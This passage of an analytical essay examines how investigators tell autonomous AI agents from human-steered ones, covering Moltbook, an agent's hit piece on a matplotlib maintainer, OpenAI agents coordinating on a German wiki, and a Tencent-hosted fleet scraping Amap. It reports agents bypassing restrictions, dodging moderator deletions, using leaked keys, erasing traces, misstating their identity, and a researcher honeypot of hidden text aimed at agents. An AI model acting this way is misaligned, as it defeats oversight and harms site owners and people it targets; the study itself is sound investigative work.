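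AISI adds that there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". This is only weak evidence that no such activity exists, because AISI does not monitor the internet for agents and found the activity on its own machines as much by luck as by design. An operator who had no security team, or who wanted the agent to attack people, would have had no alert to act on and nothing to disclose.

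### From planted agents to unknown ones

None of the researchers who planted accounts tried as hard to stay hidden as a criminal or a state might. The Notre Dame group left out profile pictures, and the YouTube agent announced itself. Several of the tests show how quickly an operator can adapt. TikTok's CAPTCHAs became manageable after the researchers spaced out their logins, and YouTube's filter let more comments through when they had no links and were posted less often. A catch rate measured on the first attempt therefore probably overstates how often a platform would catch an operator who learns from each suspension.

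The Notre Dame studies also asked people to recognise models from 2023, which are several generations old. Current models write more convincingly, so they are probably harder to recognise. Newer agents also need less human help. In 2024 the Notre Dame researchers had to create every account themselves. In the Institute's runs two years later, agents opened their own GitHub accounts, and Herald Business reports that they also got past CAPTCHAs. Replacing a suspended account used to take a person a few minutes and now requires less human effort.

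Platforms have had the same two years to improve. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit promised to strengthen its detection, and Meta says it found most of the accounts in the Israeli operation of 2026. The share of such accounts that Reddit would catch today could therefore be higher or lower than the earlier 62%. Finding out would take a new test with enough current agents to give a reliable percentage.

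Even a very good test of that kind would not show how many agents other people are running. Reddit's filters could catch 62% of AI-run accounts whether the site had a hundred of them or a million. Estimating the total also requires knowing how many agents the same filters have found among ordinary accounts, and neither Reddit nor the researchers have published that number.

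## Is a person steering the agent?

A person can steer an agent by writing its standing instructions, sending it messages while it works, or approving each post before it appears. People who read the agent's posts don't see any of this.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents only, is the largest public test of whether outsiders can still detect such steering. Within days of its opening in January 2026, accounts claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Readers disagreed about whether people had prompted them to do this.

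### How agents posted on Moltbook

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which runs continuously on its owner's computer and starts the model at regular intervals to work through a checklist, a process its developers call the heartbeat. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that the owner installed a file from Moltbook with instructions for adding the site to the agent's checklist. From then on, the agent regularly downloaded Moltbook's current instructions, read the feed and sometimes commented or posted. Joining took a single request to the site, after which a person confirmed that they owned the agent by email and with a post on X.

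No person had to take part after that, but the owner had already shaped what the agent would post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners' configuration files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and that some owners probably specify much less than others. An agent could post while its owner slept and still be repeating opinions the owner had dictated.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

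At the end of January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per person. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The ratio shows that few people owned the accounts, not that they steered them. Someone with 88 agents has less time to direct each one than someone with a single agent. Most of the registered accounts also seem never to have posted. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, counted 55,932 accounts that had posted or commented by 10 February, less than 4% of the 1.5 million registered, and identified 18,651 X accounts as owners. If those owners account for all the active agents, each had about three on average, not 88.

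Wiz's other findings give more reason to doubt who wrote individual posts. Moltbook did not check whether an "agent" was AI, so a person could publish a post with a simple web request. The database also contained every agent's access key, which was enough to post in that agent's name. Outsiders could rewrite existing posts too, and Wiz changed one to show this. Moltbook closed the last of these holes early on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. A post from before then may not come from the agent named on it, or from any agent. Wiz doesn't report how often people exploited these weaknesses.

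### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li tried to separate scheduled agents from prompted ones by their timing. A heartbeat should produce evenly spaced posts, while a person's prompts should produce irregularly spaced ones. Li used the coefficient of variation (CoV) to measure how much the gaps between an account's posts varied. The CoV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. It is 0 for perfectly even posting and about 1 for posting at random times.

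Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear. Three invented accounts show how the measure works.

| Hours between posts | Average | Standard deviation | CoV | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4.1, 3.9, 4 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Autonomous |
| 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5 | 3 | 4.6 | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 40 | 10 | 13.4 | 1.3 | Human-influenced |

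Only accounts with at least five posts had enough gaps between posts to measure, which left 9,838 of the 55,932. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. The human-influenced accounts are those with irregular timing, and they make up less than a tenth of all the accounts in the data. Readers have sometimes mistaken the 54.8% for the share of Moltbook's activity that came from people.

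### How a scheduled agent comes to look irregular

The last account in the table posts every four hours without prompting, but its owner once closed the laptop it runs on for a day and a half, and that one gap is enough to put it in the human-influenced group. Gaps can also occur when an agent checks the site and posts nothing, because the heartbeat only determines when it checks.

Researchers who ran their own agents on Moltbook had similar interruptions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes agents scheduled to run every 20 minutes for a week, or 504 sessions each. They completed about 400 each because some sessions hit technical limits. The researchers restarted those sessions by hand, occasionally at a different pace. A person therefore affected the timing, but a restart only ran the same checklist again and did not tell the agent what to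 write.

Moltbook itself also went offline in the middle of Li's observation period. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap across the shutdown. If that gap stayed in, an agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and 45 times after it, would have a CoV of about 1.7, or 1.1 if the shutdown lasted 44 hours. Li would have wrongly counted it as human-influenced either way. This may partly explain why the autonomous share was much higher, at 47.9% and 39.3%, in two short periods Li analysed after the restart.

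The shutdown is also Li's main evidence that the method works. Li did not know how any of the accounts were operated, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles was related to timing. But the restart had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that human-operated agents came back first. However, the shutdown would have left a long gap in the record of any account that had posted before it and returned promptly, and that gap alone would have made the account's timing look irregular. Li also states the opposite elsewhere in the paper, that the scheduled agents resumed first.

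Regular timing is good evidence of a timer, but a person can also use a timer to publish exactly what they want. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

Li may still be right that people were often involved. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents on isolated servers in February 2026. They could see how each action started, and people had initiated most of them. Scheduled jobs often failed until an update to OpenClaw on 10 February, the last day of Li's data. Before then, most actions that looked autonomous involved somebody noticing a failure, restarting a job or telling an agent to check its email. If Moltbook's agents had the same trouble, many of their irregular gaps came from owners who restarted or prompted the agent but didn't choose its words.

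### Who was behind the striking posts?

Li also looked for the first account to raise each of six themes that had attracted press attention. The accounts that first posted about consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency had irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an account in the unclear group, and Li could not classify the accounts that started the other two themes. Li considers it important that none of the six themes came from a clearly autonomous account. But only 15.3% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time.

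Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, which Li takes as further evidence that it depended on people who didn't come back. References to "my human" also fell, to about a quarter of their earlier share, but Li doesn't attribute those references to human prompting. Moltbook's instruction file had suggested the phrase by inviting agents to share something they had helped their human with. A fall after the restart can therefore have other causes, and the origin of the manifestos remains unknown.

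The evidence of human involvement is better for some of the most famous examples. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. Tracing a screenshot to its source is slow, but it tests the specific claim that people were repeating.

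Four other accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all of them on 5 February. These made up nearly a third of all the comments Li had collected by then. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the second comment typically followed within 12 seconds of the first. The accounts concentrated on new posts with few votes. Li infers that one person ran all four with a script. If so, that person chose the targets, and software posted the comments far faster than anyone could type.

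Posting this fast rules out a person typing the comments one after the other, but a person could still have told the agent what to say and let the software send everything at once. The four-account operation seems to have worked roughly this way. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, therefore goes too far in arguing that such timing rules out a human puppeteer for Dominus, a Moltbook agent that once posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one.

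### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change intended to speed up matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission, and according to Willison (2026) the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The Decoder reports in *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* that the agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had searched through Shambaugh's earlier contributions for signs of hypocrisy.

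Shambaugh's blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) describes how he reconstructed the account's activity from GitHub's public records. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. A person couldn't have kept this up without sleep, and Shambaugh considers it good evidence that the agent was running autonomously. He adds that it doesn't show whether the operator had ordered the attack. The operator could have done so with a short message while the agent was running.

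### What the operator said

The operator later came forward in an anonymous statement, which The Shamblog reproduces, and described the agent as a kind of social experiment. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They say they did not order the attack or read it before it appeared, and that afterwards they only told the agent to act more professionally. They kept it running for six more days.

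The operator's statement contains the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator probably left out a "not", since the surrounding sentences are denials, but readers have to rely on the operator's word about whether they told the agent what to say.

The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no mention of Shambaugh and no instruction to make personal attacks. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had been added or changed. Either a person or the agent may therefore have written the instruction that best explains the attack.

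If the statement is true, no person chose the words or the target, but the operator had set the agent up to be combative and had refused to be consulted. In that case, the agent was unsupervised in the sense used here, but its operator was still responsible for the setup.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. He gives many reasons for the first figure. The long posts appeared too close together for someone to have written them by hand, and they contained obviously invented facts. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. The operator's statement has spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts used straight apostrophes, so different authors probably wrote them.

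Most of these reasons concern who wrote the text, and they make a human author unlikely. They are weaker evidence about whether a person ordered it, because a model given a short instruction produces the same style at the same speed. The 20% estimate for a directed attack is therefore less well supported than the 5% estimate for a human author. Shambaugh also supports the 5% by citing Li's figure as an estimate of how much Moltbook activity came from people posing as bots, but the figure doesn't measure that.

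Outsiders still can't check most of the statement. It appeared on the agent's blog, which shows that its author could publish there but not who they were. The personality file could be incomplete or invented. A copy the agent posted matches it except for several missing lines at the end, but the operator could have supplied both. No logs of the operator's messages are public, and no single AI company has all the messages, because the operator switched between models from several providers.

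### Misreported autonomy

People have reasons to make an agent seem more independent than it is. On Moltbook, a person could attract attention or promote a cryptocurrency by posing as an AI that had developed its own ideas. An operator who told an agent to do something harmful might claim that it acted on its own, because that sounds better than admitting to the order. There may be no agent at all in the first case, and the agent in the second is following instructions, but in both cases the public hears that a machine acted alone.

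The matplotlib operator had some reason to tell that story. Shambaugh notes that they had an interest in playing down their role, and that somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the incident going viral, though he suspects unconnected opportunists. Neither point shows that the operator lied, but their account was unverified. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) did not mention this when it counted the incident as an example of rogue AI six weeks later.

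Researchers can also make the reverse mistake and conclude that a person is steering an unsupervised agent. Li's method does this whenever it classifies an agent as human-influenced because a laptop was closed or a server failed. If researchers corrected only for false claims of autonomy, they would undercount unsupervised agents.

Asking the agent doesn't help. MJ Rathbun wrote in a later comment that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself that advice. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that another agent, the one banned from Wikipedia, wrote "I chose them" about its articles. A model can write that whether or not a person supplied the topics.

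### Why posts rarely settle it

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that this difficulty is inherent in any system where people can instruct agents privately. For any post that an agent produced without direction, an operator could have written an instruction that led to the same text, in the same place and at the same time. Observers see only the post, its timing and the reactions to it, which would be identical in both cases, so no classifier could tell from these alone whether an operator directed the post.

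The argument rules out certainty, but some explanations can still be much more likely than others. An operator could have dictated thousands of dull comments about Python, but hardly anyone would bother. The doubt is greatest for strange or aggressive posts, which people most want explained, because those are the kind somebody might have told the agent to write.

Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one partial exception. If an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted by itself. A slow response doesn't show whether a person was involved, and even a fast one rules out only an instruction sent after the event. The operator could have told the agent weeks earlier to attack anyone who rejected its code.

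### Records that would settle it

The evidence that could decide such a case is in private records, and each kind answers a different part of the question.

| Record | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files with their edit history | Which standing orders applied, and whether a person or the agent wrote them | Orders sent as messages |
| Messages from operator to agent | Whether someone asked for the post | Messages that the operator deleted |
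| Harness log | Whether a timer, a message or an outside comment started each action | Why a person sent a message |
| Approval record | Whether the harness waited for a person before publishing | Whether that person read the post |
| Model provider's log | The full text the model received before it wrote the post | Approval given afterwards |

An operator who wants to blame the agent can alter any record on their own machine, so a copy held by someone else is better evidence. For an OpenClaw agent, the model provider's copy would be especially useful. Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw adds the agent's personality and instruction files to what the model receives on every turn. The request that produced the attack on Shambaugh should therefore have contained the personality file as it stood at that moment, probably along with any recent message from the operator. An investigator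 would need to find out which of the operator's several providers received the request, and that provider would need to have kept a copy.

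## How did outside researchers find agents that nobody had reported?

The people who found two large groups of unreported agents in 2026 had none of these private records. They worked from wiki edits, scan reports and other public pages, which gave good evidence that language models were at work and showed whose cloud they ran on. But the researchers couldn't be certain who was in charge until the companies confirmed it.

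### Looking for places where an agent could write

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, four researchers began searching the internet for other agents. They were Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. In late August they found thousands of agent-written edits on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter reported the discovery for Reuters in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The researchers published their own report on 4 September.

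Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes the appendix that describes one of their methods, which exploits a gap in a sensible restriction. A company can let an agent research the web without posting on it by allowing only the kind of request that browsers use to read a page, because most sites accept changes only through a different kind. Some old programs accept changes through either kind, so an agent restricted to reading can still leave messages on them.

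The researchers asked Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, which categories of software have this weakness, and its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. The researchers then used a script to ask it about each category in more detail. UseModWiki, a program more than twenty years old, was second on its list of wikis. Willison thinks the agents had used wikis running UseModWiki or software derived from it.

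DseWiki was an easy place to notice agents because hardly anyone else used it. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Nearly every recent edit came from an agent, so the researchers didn't have to separate the agents' edits from those of many people, as they would have on a busy wiki.

It is still unclear how the agents came to choose this wiki. Willison suggests that they were in training at the time. If agents that used the wiki scored better, training could have taught the model about it, and later agents would have known about it from the start. A simpler possibility is that the agents found the wiki much as the researchers did. Kimi K3 readily named the software, and another model trained on similar text might well produce the same list. If so, asking one language model where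 another would write is a promising way to search, but only for places that models readily name.

### Six weeks of messages

The dates of the visits from OpenAI's network come from SiliconANGLE. All the other dates below, except that of the discovery, come from Willison's summary of the report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on a UseModWiki practice page |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
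| 2 June | A moderator notices the pages and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | A week of about 13,000 edits begins |
| 19 June | Agents create backup copies of pages |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network appear |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | A last, short burst of edits on another topic |
| Late August | The researchers find the edits |

According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, the agents had to answer questions under a time limit, and their task included no instruction to work together. They left one another answers and tips for bypassing OpenAI's restrictions. SiliconANGLE adds that one set of pages let agents work out when their sessions were about to end. Other pages contained instructions for later agents.

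The moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent posted a warning that an alphabetical "deletion sweep" appeared to be under way. It named a backup page whose title began with ZZZ, which the moderator would reach last. Agents also discussed impersonating moderators, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

A wiki moderator had therefore seen the agents' work almost three months before the researchers did, but may well have taken it for ordinary spam, which moderators delete without checking who or what wrote it. Similarly, when agents from the UK AI Security Institute attacked a software project, somebody warned about the malware without mentioning AI.

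The agents also tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Seetharaman and Satter that this amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed the description.

### Edits, messages and names

Published figures for the size of the operation vary. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, and ICTbusiness gives nearly 17,000. Several accounts mention about 18,000 posts or messages. ICTbusiness places them all on DseWiki, while noze places them on "public wikis".

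The figures are consistent if the agents made nearly 17,000 edits on DseWiki and left roughly a thousand more messages on other wikis. "More than 15,000" would then be a cautious count of the same DseWiki edits. Alternatively, some edits may have contained more than one message. Either way, the figures describe largely the same material, so adding them together would count most of it twice.

The number of agents is harder to determine. The messages carried about 3,700 different self-chosen names, or roughly five messages per name. But one agent could use several names, and two agents could choose the same one. Backup copies also add edits without adding agents. The number of names therefore gives only a rough idea of the fleet's size, and it doesn't show how many agents were running at once.

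### Whose agents were they?

The speed of the edits shows that software made them. Thirteen thousand edits in a week is one every 47 seconds, day and night. A simple spam script could post just as fast, so the better evidence that the agents were language models is what they wrote. They answered each other's questions, and they responded to deletions made in alphabetical order by putting copies at the end of the alphabet, which a script with fixed steps could hardly have done.

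A person probably wasn't steering the agents, either. The tasks looked like the tests that AI companies give their models, and letting agents share answers would spoil such a test. Von Arx told Reuters that it was "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this".

The evidence for OpenAI in particular varied a lot in strength.

| Evidence | Strength | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About half the account names suggested OpenAI | Weak | Anyone can choose such a name, and a model can misstate its developer |
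| Questions typical of AI evaluations | Weak | Many companies and researchers run such tests |
| Microsoft Azure addresses | Strong for the cloud, weak for the operator | Azure has many other customers |
| Visits from OpenAI's network, then a sudden stop | Strong | Staff could have been looking into somebody else's agents |
| Reuters' unnamed sources | Strong | Readers can't question them |
| OpenAI's confirmation | Close to conclusive | It covers only the activity that OpenAI confirmed |

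The Azure evidence is weaker than it looks. ICTbusiness reports that about 98.5% of the agents' edits on DseWiki came from Azure addresses, but this shows only that nearly all the edits came from the same cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, and so do many others. A prankster with an Azure account could have invented all the names and produced just as high a percentage.

The visits from OpenAI's network are harder to dismiss. People on that network in San Francisco began browsing DseWiki, which had been almost unused until then, on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day. The agents had been posting there for about a month, so if the visits had nothing to do with the end of their activity, the chance of it ending the day after the visits began was very roughly one in thirty. OpenAI employees might have come across another company's agents, but they could not have switched those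 off. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

The burst of edits on 1 and 2 July complicates this slightly. OpenAI may have stopped one group of agents and another may have found the wiki ten days later, or OpenAI's fix may have been incomplete. The wiki's history isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because it contains only what the agents posted. The researchers could not see the agents' instructions or their actions elsewhere, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand what the agents did.

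### What OpenAI said

Before the report came out, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to findings it had not been able to review. It also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say whether the agents belonged to OpenAI.

By the next day OpenAI had confirmed the incident and promised a framework for disclosing such cases, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, meaning that the system had not followed its developers' intentions. It said it had usually treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in research publications. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI published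 the framework on 16 September and disclosed six other incidents with it.

OpenAI did not say when it had learned about the wiki. Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks. If the visitors of 21 June were employees investigating the agents, somebody at the company knew almost eleven weeks before the report appeared. Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived.

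OpenAI's confirmation settles who ran the agents on DseWiki, but reports differ on how much the company acknowledged. CTech says OpenAI acknowledged the use of "wiki sites", in the plural. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), published on 10 September, says the company had acknowledged only the German one. By then, other people had found many more.

### From one wiki to at least 14 other sites

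The four researchers published the data they had collected. Within hours, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names that the DseWiki agents had given themselves and the phrases they had reused. He was soon sharing sites that the report had not mentioned.

Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that organises on the chat service Discord. Axios reports that the group has found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most finds consist of a handful of posts. Many have not been independently confirmed, and most have not been linked to a particular company.

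Other investigators produced different totals. An update to the original report added 10 sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives at least 12, and one researcher counted 18, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*. Reuters could not verify each claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than 10 sites. The lists overlap, so the totals can't be added together, and a longer list may simply reflect a lower standard of proof.

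Many of the sites were obscure. One was a wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 for a chemistry class. Agents made nearly 30 edits to it between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

Kenneth DeGraff, another researcher, found evidence on a public statistics page for Vanderbilt University's link-shortening service. According to Nolan, the page showed tens of thousands of requests to a single campus news address, and the log also contained the agents' queries to an FBI site for crime statistics. DeGraff found that agents had searched the web for other people's access keys and used them to get the crime statistics. Those statistics were public, and the researchers stress that the agents did not hack a private FBI database.

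If an unusual name from DseWiki appears on another site in the same month and in connection with the same task, the same fleet is probably responsible. A common phrase that appears on both sites is very weak evidence. Anyone could copy the names once the report was public, so a post from June that contains one is much better evidence than a post from late September, which might come from a joker or from an agent that had read about the case.

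Searching for known names also tends to find agents that resemble those already found. A fleet that behaved differently would produce no matches, just as a search for accidental refusals missed botnets that filtered them out. The method can show that the DseWiki agents went further than first thought, but it is much less useful for finding agents from another company. The next large group was found in a different way.

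Satter and Seetharaman report that OpenAI sent notices to two of the additional organisations, the University of Toronto and a wiki host, which provides some confirmation in those cases. For most of the others, readers have to judge for themselves how similar the traces are.

### A fleet in the records of a link scanner

Urlquery.net lets people check a suspicious link without opening it on their own computer. It opens the link in a remote browser and publishes a record of what happened. An agent without its own browser can misuse the service as one, but each use leaves a public record. In September 2026 the research nonprofit Transluce linked some of these records to OpenAI's agents.

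The Swarmchasers found another fleet there. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October to get data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The Indian Express article *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* puts the number at 2,818.

The agents' questions were mundane, typically about which entrance of a zoo, park or hospital most Amap users travel to. At Chengdu Zoo, 71% went to the North Gate. In a preliminary report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data*, researchers counted 2,048 scans for 216 places up to 4 October, 1,810 of them on that last day. Each run dealt with one place, so the agents made nine or ten attempts per place on average. Four to eight runs were usually active at once, but the researchers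 caution that a few fast agents could have produced the same pattern.

Amap's defences against automated visitors blocked the agents' ordinary requests. The agents then tried other routes, including the scanner, services that fetch pages on a user's behalf, test servers not meant for the public, and access keys that other people had left in published code.

Most attempts failed. TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* reports that in a snapshot of 2,372 records, nearly half ended on an empty map page or a login prompt, and almost a quarter on a blank tab. The entrance figures that came back were mostly from stored copies of pages. One key exposed in another company's code returned real data. The researchers couldn't tell whose account paid for that data, whether an agent had read a given result, or whether it had finished its task.

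Eicher and colleagues call the group a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no evidence that its agents communicated with one another while they ran. The agents could have behaved similarly because they had similar tasks and a shared harness. On DseWiki, by contrast, the messages between agents were the main evidence.

### Tracing the agents to Tencent

The scan records didn't show where the agents were running, because the scanner's browser had made the visits. The researchers found better evidence in the temporary inboxes on a public website where the agents' programs sent their results. The website also shows the network address and software used to create each inbox.

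Tom's Hardware reports that 15 of the 16 readable inboxes connected with Amap came from Tencent Cloud, and a script created 13 of them. The sixteenth came from Iraq and looked like the work of a person unconnected to the fleet. According to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, the full report links all 17 inboxes the researchers inspected to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong.

One inbox provided especially good evidence. It received a request from Tencent Cloud one second after it was created, and 35 seconds before its address appeared anywhere public. Only the system that created the inbox could have known the address by then, so the request couldn't have come from a curious outsider who found it in the scanner's records.

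Nine requests also carried the name "hysandbox-ats", which belonged to a proxy, a computer that passes on traffic for others. The preliminary report concluded that Tencent's own models were probably behind the fleet, because "Hy" suggested Hunyuan, the name of Tencent's AI unit and its models. But whoever runs a proxy can give it any name. Even if the name was accurate, it identified only the test environment, which can run anybody's model. Tencent later said that the models were not its own.

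### Hidden text and a reply

The Swarmchasers published their preliminary report on 4 October, while the fleet was still running. They then found a message in one of the inboxes suggesting that the agents had come across the report. This gave the Swarmchasers a way to contact the agents.

The researchers added text to the report that human readers could not see but an agent fetching the page would receive. The text advertised a service that would take requests for web data and pass them to an agent able to operate a computer. The researchers actually ran the service themselves, with help from a Claude agent. According to TechRadar, the text also made false claims, such as that the service had already helped other agents. The fleet's agents began writing to the service on 7 October.

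The text offered help with the agents' own task, unlike the bait in the first honeypots for AI agents, so an agent could respond without disobeying its operator.

The researchers asked one agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents. The agent answered neither question but described itself as an automated research agent whose operator was checking a fact about a tourist site. The researchers then helped it check the number of entrance labels on Amap and asked about its environment. It said it was running in a restricted Tencent "hysandbox" in the cloud, with no direct connection to the public internet. It declined to give further details for security reasons.

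Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone other than an operator had communicated with a running rogue fleet. The exchange confirms that something connected with the fleet could read a page, understand an offer and write a relevant reply. It is weaker evidence of who ran the fleet than it looks. The preliminary report had already named both Tencent Cloud and the proxy, and an agent that had found the hidden text had received that report, so it could have repeated the name from it.

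The exchange doesn't show that the agent was unsupervised either. Each of its two replies arrived just under seven minutes after the researchers' message, long enough for a person to read and approve a draft. By confirming the labels, the researchers also helped the agent complete its task, so anyone studying the fleet's success rate should leave that run out.

### Agents that called themselves Claude

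Some of the scans carried the label "claude". Tom's Hardware puts the number at 211, about a tenth of the scans in the preliminary report. Taken at face value, the labels would mean that Anthropic's model was trying to get round Alibaba's defences from inside Tencent's cloud.

Eicher and colleagues consider the agents that identified themselves as Claude "likely mistaken". According to Tom's Hardware, the code behind these scans matched Chinese models, not Claude.

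A model can easily misidentify itself because it produces whatever name its training and instructions make most likely, rather than looking its name up. If the training text included conversations with Claude, a different model may learn to introduce itself as Claude. An operator can also tell an agent to give a false name, and agents in the honeypot experiments usually did so.

A large number of labels doesn't make the claim much stronger. Eicher and colleagues observe that once Claude has named itself in a conversation, it also uses that name in a tag. If other models do the same, one wrong answer early in a run could lead to a long series of wrong labels. The 211 scans may therefore reflect far fewer separate mistakes.

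Tencent said the models came from third parties, which makes it a little harder to rule out Claude. Otherwise, the researchers could have argued that a Tencent environment was likely to run Tencent models. The code comparison is still evidence against the models being Claude, but TechRadar reports that the researchers could not conclusively identify them, and Tencent's published remarks don't name them.

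About half of the agents' names on DseWiki suggested OpenAI, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. However, an investigator who trusted such names would probably have been wrong about Tencent's fleet. Names can help investigators decide where to look next, but proof has to come from something the model didn't write, such as network records or an operator's admission.

### Tencent's explanation

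Two days after the full report appeared on 14 October, Tencent's Hunyuan unit responded in a post on X. It said it had been using the agents to evaluate third-party models, that some had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior", and that its review had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It also said it was tightening network controls and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, this appears to be the first time a major Chinese company has acknowledged such an incident. Alibaba declined to comment.

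The tasks don't fit well with the more suspicious explanation that Tencent was deliberately collecting data from Alibaba, a competitor. A company that wanted the data would try to gather it in bulk, but the agents had a single small question to answer in each run. On 30 September they also tried to get figures from a cancer statistics site in British Columbia, which would be of no use to a map business. The preliminary report had suggested that the runs were an evaluation before Tencent said anything, and a source familiar with Tencent's work told the researchers the same.

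The word "unintended" does not explain why the agents behaved as they did. TechRadar points out that the agents had hardly any legitimate way to answer a test that required data shown only on Amap, because they had no browser that could get past Amap's defences. Tencent may not have intended the workarounds, but the test seems to have rewarded them. Tencent has also not explained why the fleet carried on for four days after the preliminary report. Either nobody responsible had read it, or stopping the agents took that long.

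### The agents that could be found

The investigators relied on services that publish their records. Anyone can read a wiki's edit history, the link scanner publishes its scans, and the inbox service shows where each inbox came from. If the agents had exchanged messages by email or in a private chat, outsiders would have had nothing to search.

The agents also hid badly. Many of those on DseWiki used a name that pointed to their developer. They shared advice on avoiding detection, including the use of Tor, but their backup pages added to the evidence. On 1 October the firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 additional websites, and that some had gone further than those on DseWiki by trying to erase records or make them inaccessible (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites*). The firm worked from public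 data for 48 hours, so it would have missed any attempt whose traces had been completely erased.

Both confirmed operators were large companies running tests. Outsiders can recognise OpenAI's network, and both companies had reputations to protect and good reason to answer once the reports were public. A criminal or a hobbyist with a rented server can say nothing, which may be one reason most of the sites on the Swarmchasers' list have no confirmed operator.

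The restrictions on the agents probably also made them easier to find. The DseWiki agents were only supposed to read, so they left their messages on one of the few kinds of site where a read request could change a page. Tencent's agents had no suitable browser, so they borrowed one that published everything it did. An agent with unrestricted internet access and its own email account, like the one that wrote to KALW, would not need either workaround.

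## What can AI developers see, and what do they miss?

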